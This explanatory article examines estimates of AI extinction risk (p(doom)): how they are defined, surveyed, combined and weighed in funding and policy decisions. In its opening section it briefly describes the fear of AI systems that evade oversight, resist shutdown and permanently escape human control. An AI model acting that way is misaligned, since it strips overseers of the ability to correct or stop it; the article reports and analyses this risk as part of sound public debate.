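# Estimates of AI extinction risk: what research would change them, and whether they affect decisions

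## What an estimate of AI extinction risk states

An estimate of AI extinction risk is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence causing the death of all humans. Researchers, company heads, forecasters and survey respondents have given estimates from far below 1% to above 99%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) attributes the high estimates to two broad fears. One is that people will use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design pathogens. The other is that people will lose control of AI systems that can evade oversight and resist shutdown. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) traces the worry to online forums of the 1990s. In 2023, hundreds of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside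 pandemics and nuclear war.

Insiders call such a figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, citing the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. People who give a p(doom) often don't define doom or say by what date it would happen. The debate over these figures is about what evidence could change them, and whether a change should affect, or does affect, what governments, companies, funders and individuals do.

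### The argument of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train language models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate of the chance: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI smarter than any human.

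Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found the field of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given figures of similar size before the post. That record doesn't fit very well with the views of some readers, who took the post for a blunder or for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Axios attributed the public alarm partly to a difference in how people use such numbers. Inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside took it as something like a failure rate, comparable to a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash, which no passenger would accept.

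Hubinger's statement was more exact than most estimates of this risk. It specified an event (all humans die), a cause (AI) and a deadline (roughly September 2036), and it gave a lower bound on the probability. Restatements lost much of this precision within days. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) attacked the figure but restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, more than doubling the implied annual risk. L'Express attributed the figure to Coxon and dropped the "more than".

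Coxon had given no number. He wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" that could come "in the next few years". The three men had described two different events and three different periods, although they were on the same side and the public heard one warning.

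### Degrees of belief

Hubinger reported a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim considers it as likely as drawing the red ball blindly from an urn with nine white balls and one red one. Engineers can estimate the risk of a plane crash by dividing past crashes by flights, but there are no past human extinctions to count, and Grey and Segerie point out that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are making "a wild guess", although Hinton himself has put the figure at 10% to 20%.

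One can usually check a forecaster's probabilities against events. About one in ten of the claims she gives a 10% probability should come true. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock demanded that vague experts tie their forecasts to an objective measure and set a deadline, then waited for the outcome. Waiting is a poor test of an extinction forecast, because nobody would be alive to see it confirmed. The two demands are still useful, because without a measure and a deadline nobody can tell whether two people with different figures disagree.

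### The event, the date and the condition

Three outcomes recur in these estimates. Extinction is the death of all humans, though some studies also count near-extinction. For example, one question in *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world run by AI systems in which humans can never regain control. The third outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, from which the survivors could recover.

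Extinction would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, and it is always an existential catastrophe. A consistent person therefore cannot think extinction more probable than either of the other two outcomes. Either of those two can be the more probable, because neither implies the other. An AI-enforced dictatorship might last forever and kill few people, while an engineered plague might kill a billion but leave civilisation able to rebuild.

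Some well-known estimates are hard to compare because they concern different events. Hinton's 10% to 20%, as reported by Axios, is for extinction. Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly", so he could still agree with Hinton about the probability of extinction. One person can also give different figures for different events. In a passage that appears in the essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill gives a 2.6% probability to misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and calls that his p(doom). He gives about 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Someone who counted both would report his estimate as over 10%.

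An estimate's end date matters just as much. Harford reports that the AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that includes Tetlock, put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Estimates can be much higher over longer periods. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years.

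Definitions do not explain every gap, however. The AI forecasters disagree with Hubinger about the risk itself. Their event is broader than his and their deadline is some fourteen years later, so anyone who accepted his figure would have to give their event a probability above 10%, but the forecasters give it less than 5%.

An estimate may also depend on a condition, whether or not it is stated. Hubinger said in a follow-up that current models pose a "low" risk and that he worries about superintelligence, so his 10% must depend heavily on how likely he thinks somebody is to build it soon. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, warned that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". His warning includes no estimate of how likely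 they are to build it that way.

Speakers more often leave out what response from society their estimate assumes. Optimists in the L.A. Times article expect people, governments and companies to fix problems as they appear, as they did with the Y2K bug, so a low estimate from one of them already assumes those fixes. As a reader commenting on Hanania pointed out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a low forecast does not show that regulation is unnecessary, because the forecaster may be predicting that regulation will come.

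For these reasons, one set of beliefs can produce very different estimates, as a hypothetical forecaster illustrates. She thinks there is a 20% chance that developers build superintelligence by 2035 and a 50% chance that they do so by 2050. If they build it, she thinks there is a 40% chance that humans soon lose control permanently, and that a quarter of those cases would end with everyone dead. Her 40% is the average of two scenarios she considers equally likely: 60% if governments and companies add no new safeguards, and 20% if they do. She ignores all other causes of disaster.

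| Her credence | Existential catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 8% | 2% |
| By 2050 | 20% | 5% |
| By 2050, if developers build superintelligence | 40% | 10% |
| By 2050, if they build it and nobody adds safeguards | 60% | 15% |

She could give a journalist any number from 2% to 60% without changing her mind about anything.

### The middle answer and the average

Surveys add a step by combining many people's credences into one number. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried expert lowers their answer from 80% to 20%, the mean falls to 8% and the median stays at 5%.

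The median describes the expert in the middle, while the mean suits somebody who has no idea which of the five experts to believe and gives each an equal chance of being right, so neither is the single correct summary. Real survey answers are skewed in much the same way. Hanania reproduces a December 2024 survey on extinction or extreme disempowerment in which a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, the median was 10%, and the top quarter ranged from 25% to 100%. Grey and Segerie cite a 2023 survey in which the mean estimate for extinction within 100 years was 14.4%, which for the same reason shouldn't be read as the typical respondent's estimate.

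### From a credence to a choice

Using a probability to make a decision also requires knowing what is at stake. Expected value combines the two by averaging the possible results, each weighted by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses it to consider whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (He means 0.1 percentage points. A relative cut of 0.1% in a 10% risk would save a tenth as many.) The eight million is an average, because the work would have a one in a thousand chance of saving more than eight billion people and would otherwise save none.

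In the university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information*, Doss-Gollin (2026) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying it causes 5 units of inconvenience whatever the weather, and getting soaked causes 50. Without the umbrella, the expected inconvenience is 15, which is 30% of 50, so it makes sense to carry it. If the chance of rain were 10%, the expected inconvenience would be 5 with or without the umbrella. That 10% is the decision threshold, the probability at which the best choice switches from one option to another. The best choice is the same whether the chance of rain is 30% or 90%, because both are above the threshold.

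Checking a perfect forecast before deciding would let her carry the umbrella only on wet days, cutting her expected cost from 5 to 1.50. The forecast is therefore worth 3.50 to her. This amount is the decision value of the information, which is the expected gain from choosing after learning something rather than before.

Actual forecasts are imperfect and only shift the odds. Suppose one weather service forecasts a 15% chance of rain on half of all mornings and 45% on the other half. It moves the walker's credence by 15 points every day but never below her threshold, so she always takes the umbrella and the service is worth nothing to her. A second service forecasts 33% on nine mornings out of ten, which barely changes her credence, and 3% on the tenth. On the tenth morning she leaves the umbrella at home and saves 3.50 in expectation, so the service is worth 0.35 a day.

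Researchers who study AI risk also use "value of information" to mean how much, in expectation, learning the answer to one question would inform a forecast on another. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used this measure, called forecast value of information, to look for questions whose near-term answers would most inform forecasts of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study and based its measurements on conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. They estimated the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 on the assumption that some nearer event does or does not happen. The measure can help researchers identify which findings would change a forecast, but it doesn't account for the costs or options involved in a decision.

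### Two disputes

The first dispute is about what could change experts' estimates. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question with the same deadline, so they must disagree about something in the world, and evidence could in principle bear on it.

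The second dispute is about whether a change in the estimates would alter any choice. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024 that appeared again in autumn 2026, rejects the figures as a basis for policy because they are unreliable, but grants that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would obviously make the matter a top priority. Another reader of Hanania doubts that the number matters much even if it is reliable. This reader thinks chances of 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. If that is right, a discovery that lowered an expert's estimate from 17% to 2% would be major progress on the first dispute but should change policy very little.

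The probability of extinction needed to justify a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. California enacted a framework in September 2026 for independent bodies to check AI systems against state law, while US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator had set safety rules. A legislator whose estimate fell from 15% to 3% might keep supporting the checks but stop supporting the ban. So might one whose estimate fell only from 6% to 4%, if her threshold for the ban were 5%. She could also change her vote without changing her estimate, if she learned that nobody could enforce the ban.

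## Two views on whether the size of the estimate matters

People who agree that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether it helps to know how likely that is. Some think the exact figure hardly matters once it passes about 1%. Others would give up billions of dollars of safety spending for a figure everyone could trust. People argued for both views in the comments under a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

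### The case that 1% is enough

In the post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a writer with the username harsimony thinks that nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers have a less than 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If so, a 1% chance from AI this century is enough to rank AI first. Learning that the true figure was 40% wouldn't help someone choose which of these dangers to work on.

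The post makes a similar argument about choosing between AI safety projects. Whether p(doom) is 1% or 99%, people "probably need to try as many things as possible, and quickly". It challenges readers to name a project that they would firmly reject at 1% to 10% but support at 90% to 99%, or the reverse. In a later comment, harsimony extended the argument to governments and companies, saying that in a perfect world, a 1% chance of extinction would make them very cautious, and they would not need to narrow the range further.

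Some people with low estimates agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought worried specialists and sceptics together. One of the sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". With eight billion people alive, those forecasts imply 48 million and 1.2 billion expected deaths. Another sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

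When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe from about 5% to over 10%, the change had little visible effect. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, points out that his main conclusion, that the risk is "disturbingly substantive", would have been true at either figure. The questioner couldn't tell whether any of his recommendations had changed.

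This argument assumes that the risk is above 1%, which many people dispute. A LessWrong commenter called Dagon asked whether the 1% was for the next 10 years or the next 80, and whether the true figure might be closer to 0.1%. Dagon also doubted the ranking, because anyone who counts the loss of 90% of the population as an existential catastrophe may have to put the risk from nuclear war or a pandemic above 1%. In response, harsimony accepted that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what doesn't matter. This is a large concession, because the sceptics' 0.12% and the specialists' 20% are two orders of magnitude apart, on either side of 1%. A reader who doesn't know which group to trust can't yet use the argument.

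People also can't assume 1% as a modest starting point. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which somebody who hasn't shown that a claim is likely gives it a small probability anyway and relies on the enormous stakes to make it important. His targets are claims about the long-term future, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk that people can reduce. At most a hundred mutually exclusive claims can each have a 1% chance of being true, and people can invent far more than that about the future. Thorstad invents a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^-100.

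Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers he criticises, had written that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" establishes high stakes in expectation. Yetter-Chappell replied that he was explaining how expected value works and had chosen the number as an illustration. The two positions are compatible, because a 1% chance of extinction would be reason enough to act, but somebody still has to argue that the chance is that high. For AI there is at least some basis for such an argument, and the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% is far higher than the probability of endless carols.

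### The case that credible estimates are worth billions

Carl Shulman, who said he worked on prioritization, replied that the LessWrong post was the opposite of his experience. He said he would "happily accept" "robust broadly credible values" for p(doom) instead of billions of dollars for risk reduction, and would feel civilisation's prospects had substantially improved.

Shulman gave two main reasons. First, such forecasts determine how funders divide money between causes, and how much good they must expect from a project before they fund it. Second, and even more important in his view, the forecasts determine whether some actions do more good than harm. His main example was a race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can). A government that races lowers the chance that somebody else gets AGI first and uses it badly, but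 raises the chance of a catastrophic accident with its own AI. Whether it should race therefore depends on how the two dangers compare. Shulman thought the same comparison would affect how long companies delay a release for safety testing and whether researchers bother to prepare in advance.

Shulman wanted an estimate that others would accept, not just a better private guess. An estimate that only its author believes can change only its author's choices, and a race involves several governments and companies. If they all accepted the same high estimate, each would have more reason to slow down and to expect the others to do so.

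Shulman cited Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, argued that good answers to some hard questions would let people spend a lot more money productively. One of these questions is how difficult alignment will be. An appendix, *Detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, explains why the answer could reverse a funder's strategy. Most actions that help careful people build powerful AI first also risk speeding up its development and intensifying the race. Most actions that encourage caution risk making careful developers lose to somebody worse, because they are the most likely to listen and may slow down.

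Karnofsky wrote that if there were good arguments that alignment is very hard and requires "heroic coordination", funders could put a huge amount of money and talent into spreading those arguments and pressing for cooperation. If there were good arguments that alignment is easier, they could instead speed up the countries, companies or people who seem likely to make wise decisions. If alignment can't be achieved for systems built with deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI, funders could support other methods and campaign against further investment in deep learning.

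Karnofsky granted that some "robustly helpful actions" don't depend much on the answer. He also said he couldn't easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would substantially shift his view of how hard alignment is. He knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would substantially change readers' views on it. So while Shulman's trade of billions of dollars for a credible figure may be a good one, there may be nobody who can supply the figure.

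The difficulty of alignment is also different from p(doom). Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard can have a low p(doom) if she expects governments to cooperate to hold back superintelligence. By Karnofsky's reasoning, a funder who shared her view of alignment should still spend heavily to bring about that cooperation. His argument is a good reason to study how hard alignment is, but it gives less support to Shulman's wish for an overall estimate of the risk.

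### The level of risk and the amount an action removes

Shulman's reply surprised harsimony, who asked whether he would prefer knowing for certain that p(doom) was, say, 10% to spending billions on reducing the risk. Dagon had pointed out that the value of working on a risk depends on how much one can change it, and harsimony agreed that this was more useful to know.

As an example, harsimony then claimed that lowering the risk from 10% to 1% and lowering it from 99% to 90% would both multiply the expected value of the future by ten. This is correct only for the drop from 99% to 90%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The drop from 10% to 1% raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the expected value by 1.1.

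The two reductions are still equally valuable, because each removes nine percentage points of risk. With eight billion lives at stake, either would save 720 million lives in expectation. The ratio is a poor guide to the benefit, because raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1% would also multiply it by ten but save only a tenth as many lives as raising it from 1% to 10%. So harsimony was right that the starting point doesn't matter when two actions remove the same number of percentage points.

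People rarely know how many percentage points an action would remove from the risk, and the answer depends partly on the starting level. An action can't remove more risk than there is, so nobody can remove nine points from a risk of 1%. How much the starting level matters beyond that depends on how the action works. For example, one hypothetical project is a safety test that every AI company adopts and that prevents a tenth of all catastrophes, whatever their cause. Another is a vaccine programme that completely removes one danger, a plague designed with AI, which would have a 1% chance of killing everyone if it were the only danger. Any other dangers are independent of the plague.

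| Total risk before the project | Points removed by the safety test | Points removed by the vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1 |

The test is worth ninety times as much in the most dangerous world as in the safest. The vaccines are worth about a tenth as much there, because something else would probably kill the people they save. A funder who can afford only one project should choose the vaccines if the total risk is 1% and the test if it is 90%. This partly answers harsimony's challenge to name projects whose merits depend on p(doom). The post's author had avoided such cases by treating AI risk as "a single hard step", so that fixing one problem would make everybody safe.

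Real funders lack the numbers for such a table. In the same discussion, harsimony knew of no work that tried to estimate how much different projects would lower p(doom), but was very interested in reading some.

### Which choices depend on the figure

Whether to fund more safety research is the clearest case of a choice that doesn't depend much on the level of risk. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They offered that number as a plausible lower bound, not a measurement. If the catastrophe were extinction, the spending would save an expected 80,000 of the people now alive, at $12,500 each. Governments of rich countries routinely pay far more than that to prevent a death. The calculation depends on how much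 the spending reduces the risk, so the result is the same whether the total risk is 1% or 99%, provided the 1 in 100,000 figure holds at both levels. How much to spend in all is harder to settle, because the most promising projects should get money first and later ones will remove less risk per dollar. The economist Charles Jones has built a model of that question.

A pause in AI development is different because it could do a lot of harm. Suppose a government decides that a ten-year pause would do as much harm, through delayed medicines and lost income, as a 2% chance of extinction. If the pause would halve the risk, it is worth having only when the risk is above 4%. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, the risk has to be above 20%. At a risk of 1%, even a pause that removed all of it would do more harm than good. The forecaster who would respond identically to 1% and 25% is therefore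 wrong about this pause, at least if the event is extinction. The same forecaster would be right about a much less harmful precaution. For example, a testing requirement that halved the risk and did only as much harm as a 0.1% chance of extinction would be worth having at any risk above 0.2%, and both forecasts are well above that.

A similar calculation shows what divides Shulman and harsimony over racing. Imagine a government that considers a rival's getting AGI first to be a fifth as bad as extinction. By racing, it could raise its own chance of being first by 20 percentage points. That is worth as much to it as removing 4 points of extinction risk. However, hurried work would increase the risk of a fatal accident by half. If that risk is 1%, racing adds half a point, and the government should race. If the risk is 25%, racing adds 12.5 points, and the government shouldn't. Its decision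 threshold is 8%. (This ignores the overlap between the two dangers.)

harsimony had told Shulman that a p(doom) above 1% seemed sufficient to determine the signs of different interventions. For this government it isn't, because racing is still the better choice at 1%, 3% or 7%. But a government that thought a rival's victory only a fiftieth as bad as extinction would have a threshold of 0.8%, and for it harsimony would be right. Two people who agree on p(doom) can thus disagree about racing because they have different opinions of the rival. The level would also drop out of the decision if hurried work added a fixed number of points to the risk, for instance 5, whatever the risk was to begin with. Racing would then always be a mistake for the first government.

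The first government's case also gives a rough value for the estimate Shulman wanted. Suppose that government thinks the accident risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%. The average is 13%, so without more information it won't race. If it learned that the true figure was 1%, it would race, and gain the equivalent of a 3.5-point cut in extinction risk. There is an even chance of that, so the information is worth 1.75 points. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, $1 billion of spending cuts the risk by only a thousandth of a point, so the same benefit would take $1.75 trillion. Their bound may be much too low, and the government would have to believe the estimate and act on it, but on numbers like these it isn't strange to prefer the estimate to billions of dollars.

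In harsimony's question, the government knows beforehand that the answer will be 10%, which would be strange. Revising the estimate from 13% to 10% wouldn't change its decision, so the government would gain nothing from the revision.

Somebody writing as Froolow gave funders similar advice using a different argument. Froolow added uncertainty about each input to Carlsmith's model of AI risk and concluded that low-risk worlds are more likely than intuition suggests. According to the Effective Altruism Forum question, Froolow recommended that funders prepare separate strategies for a high-risk world and a low-risk one, rather than a single strategy for a middling risk, and that they spend much more on finding out which world we are in. This recommendation supports Shulman's view. But Froolow also wanted to shift resources from asking about the overall risk to narrower questions, such as whether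 humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources from taking over the world.

### The Pascal's mugging objection

Expected-value arguments like these face another objection, which applies however precise the estimate is. In a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim hands over five dollars. *Pascal's mugging* explains that paying seems to have the higher expected value even if the threat is very unlikely to be genuine. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed. *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* says that if people paid con artists who claimed to be aliens in need of help, the con artists would absorb the whole planet's resources, leaving nothing for a real alien who turned up later.

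Critics say that appeals to work on AI safety have the same form as Pascal's mugging. A common reply is that p(doom) is far from tiny. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply fails. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. The relevant probability is that of making a difference, which can be tiny even if p(doom) is high.

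Thornley nevertheless thinks that AI safety work passes the test. He writes that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is thin evidence, because an indirect connection to a president doesn't show that the president will listen or that the advice is good. Work meant to lower the risk can also raise it, for example by helping a reckless company build more capable systems, so anyone estimating their chance of averting a catastrophe has to subtract their chance of causing one.

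Two replies to Thornley's post are stronger. One commenter observed that people usually cite a high p(doom) when arguing about what a government or society should do. A government plausibly can avert a large part of the risk, so a high p(doom) does answer the objection in that case. Thornley agreed that the missing premise was safe enough to leave unstated in arguments about governments, but thought it far too doubtful in arguments about one person's choice of career.

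The other reply was that many small contributions can add up to a large one. Suppose 10,000 people working on safety together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each person then contributes a one in a million chance of preventing extinction, or 8,000 lives saved in expectation. It would be odd to tell them all to stop because each person's chance is so small, since the entire reduction in risk would then be lost.

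Some writers have proposed ignoring very small probabilities, and the mathematician Émile Borel put the cut-off at around one in a million, which is the average worker's chance in this example. But *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely act to prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which carries about that risk of death. *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response* adds basic scientific research and campaigning for a political outsider, which can be reasonable even though they probably have very low chances of a breakthrough.

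The objection is stronger against arguments that count the people who might live in the far future. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% in every century, people who survived this century could expect humanity to last only about four more. To get trillions of future lives, one must also assume that the risk will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad objects that defenders of this view answer each doubt by giving the disputed claim a modest probability. If three such claims are independent and each has a 1% probability, the chance that all three are true is one in a million, even before considering whether a particular donation would make a difference. The estimate of 80,000 lives for $1 billion counts only people alive today, so it avoids this problem.

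### Whether timelines matter more

The LessWrong post says it's unclear whether changing people's p(doom) or their timelines, which are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, would change anyone's strategy. Some readers accept this about p(doom) but not about timelines. One commenter compares humanity to a person in a car with failed brakes, speeding down a steep road towards a cliff. Whether the car will reach the edge in one minute or ten days determines which escapes are worth trying, while the chance of dying in the fall only has to be high enough to get the driver to act. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* also considers timelines more important to discuss, because they directly affect decisions.

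The questioner on the Effective Altruism Forum had found a concrete example in the essay *AGI Timelines in Governance*, which showed that different actions make sense depending on whether AGI arrives within about five to ten years or later. Even there, readers needed only a rough forecast of whether AGI would come before or after about 2030, a date now just over three years away. The questioner looked for something similar about p(doom) and was disappointed. Shulman had listed decisions that depend on p(doom) but not the figures at which they would change. To show what was missing, the questioner made up some thresholds: racing for AGI with less concern about accidents if p(doom) is under 2%, definitely not racing if it is over 10%, and treating racing as a last resort in between.

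This suggests that timelines are easier to use, though not that they matter more. They can rule out slow plans, since a ten-year research programme won't help if AGI is three years away. But to decide how much to sacrifice, people also need to know how large the danger is. Jumping out of the moving car and breaking a leg is sensible if the driver would probably die going over the cliff, but foolish if the drop is small. Whether to make the sacrifices a pause in AI development would require depends on the risk in the same way.

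Karnofsky combines the two in one of the questions in his appendix, where he asks how much AI developers would need to slow down to bring the probability of a world run by misaligned AI below some chosen level. A government that knew the answer could work out how long a pause would have to last and weigh its drawbacks against the reduction in risk. It couldn't do that with only a date for AGI and a figure for p(doom).

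## The view that a single probability is the wrong thing to ask for

Shulman and harsimony disagreed about how much a good estimate of the risk would be worth, but both assumed that the estimate would be a single probability. Other writers think this is the wrong thing to ask for, because a probability doesn't show how much its author knows. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2006) writes in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that probability is "not good at representing ignorance". In his example, someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a 50% chance, but someone who has no idea how the coin is weighted may also say 50%, because they have no reason to favour either side.

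The two people should respond differently to evidence. After three heads in a row, the first should still say 50%, while the second should say 80% if she began by thinking every possible weighting equally likely. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more tosses would want to know which of them gave the estimate.

### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a 2026 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn argues that ignorance matters far more than chance in estimates of AI catastrophe. He explains the difference with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

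You know that one of the die's six sides has a star and two are blank, but you haven't seen the other three. The evidence for rolling a star therefore amounts to 1/6, or 17%, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Unlike a credence, it doesn't take account of what the unseen sides might show. At most four sides can have stars, so the Plausibility of a star, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6, or 67%. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

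Lohn suggests recording an expert's view of AI risk as three numbers that add up to one: how certain she is of catastrophe, how certain she is of no catastrophe, and how ignorant she is. For the die, this "confidence triplet" is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn obtains a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. Two very different experts can then report the same probability:

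| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts can give the same 25% probability of catastrophe for different reasons. One thinks she knows everything relevant, and that the world is random enough to produce a catastrophe one time in four. The other knows almost nothing, and the little evidence she has puts the odds at three to one against catastrophe.

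The second row depends heavily on Lohn's formula, which assumes that the 99.6% the expert doesn't know resembles the 0.4% she does. If she split that 99.6% evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, as many people would, she would report nearly 50%. But a policymaker who hears only "25%" still can't tell whether it comes from somebody well informed or somebody guessing.

Triplets might also show where two people disagree. Lohn puts the worried and sceptical groups from the 2024 adversarial project at 25% and 0.1%, slightly further apart than the 20% and 0.12% quoted earlier. He shows that both groups could hold the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Nobody asked either group the questions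 that would settle whether this is the true explanation, but Lohn doubts it, because the worried group saw positive evidence for catastrophe in the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct.

### Combining two experts

In another of Lohn's examples, expert A is 15% confident of catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. If each puts all their remaining confidence on safety, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, where one expert expects catastrophe and the other expects safety.

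Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule divides the conflict proportionally between the other two numbers by dividing each by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. If the experts had meant they were ignorant about everything beyond their 15% and 20%, there would be no conflict, and the combined Belief would be far higher. Both rules are for experts with independent evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average, for experts who have read the same articles.

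| What the experts meant, and the rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certain about the rest, Dempster's rule | 4% | 4% |
| Certain about the rest, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorant about the rest, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certain about the rest, logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

The 4% is surprising because it is much lower than either expert's figure. Dempster's rule gives the same result here as a Bayesian calculation that starts from an even chance of catastrophe, so each expert's low figure counts as evidence against catastrophe. If the calculation started from 1%, the same figures would count as evidence for catastrophe and together raise the estimate to 81%. Anyone using the rule on AI risk would need to defend starting from an even chance.

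Lohn calls the variety of results "an important shortcoming". He also doesn't claim that experts can estimate Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability, since all three are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He recommends only that policymakers continue to ask for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

### The argument that the estimates are too unreliable for policy

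Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", think governments should disregard probability estimates of AI extinction altogether. They argue that a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, an accepted theory or her own track record, and that all three are missing for AI extinction.

There are no past human extinctions to count, so forecasters of AI risk have looked to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

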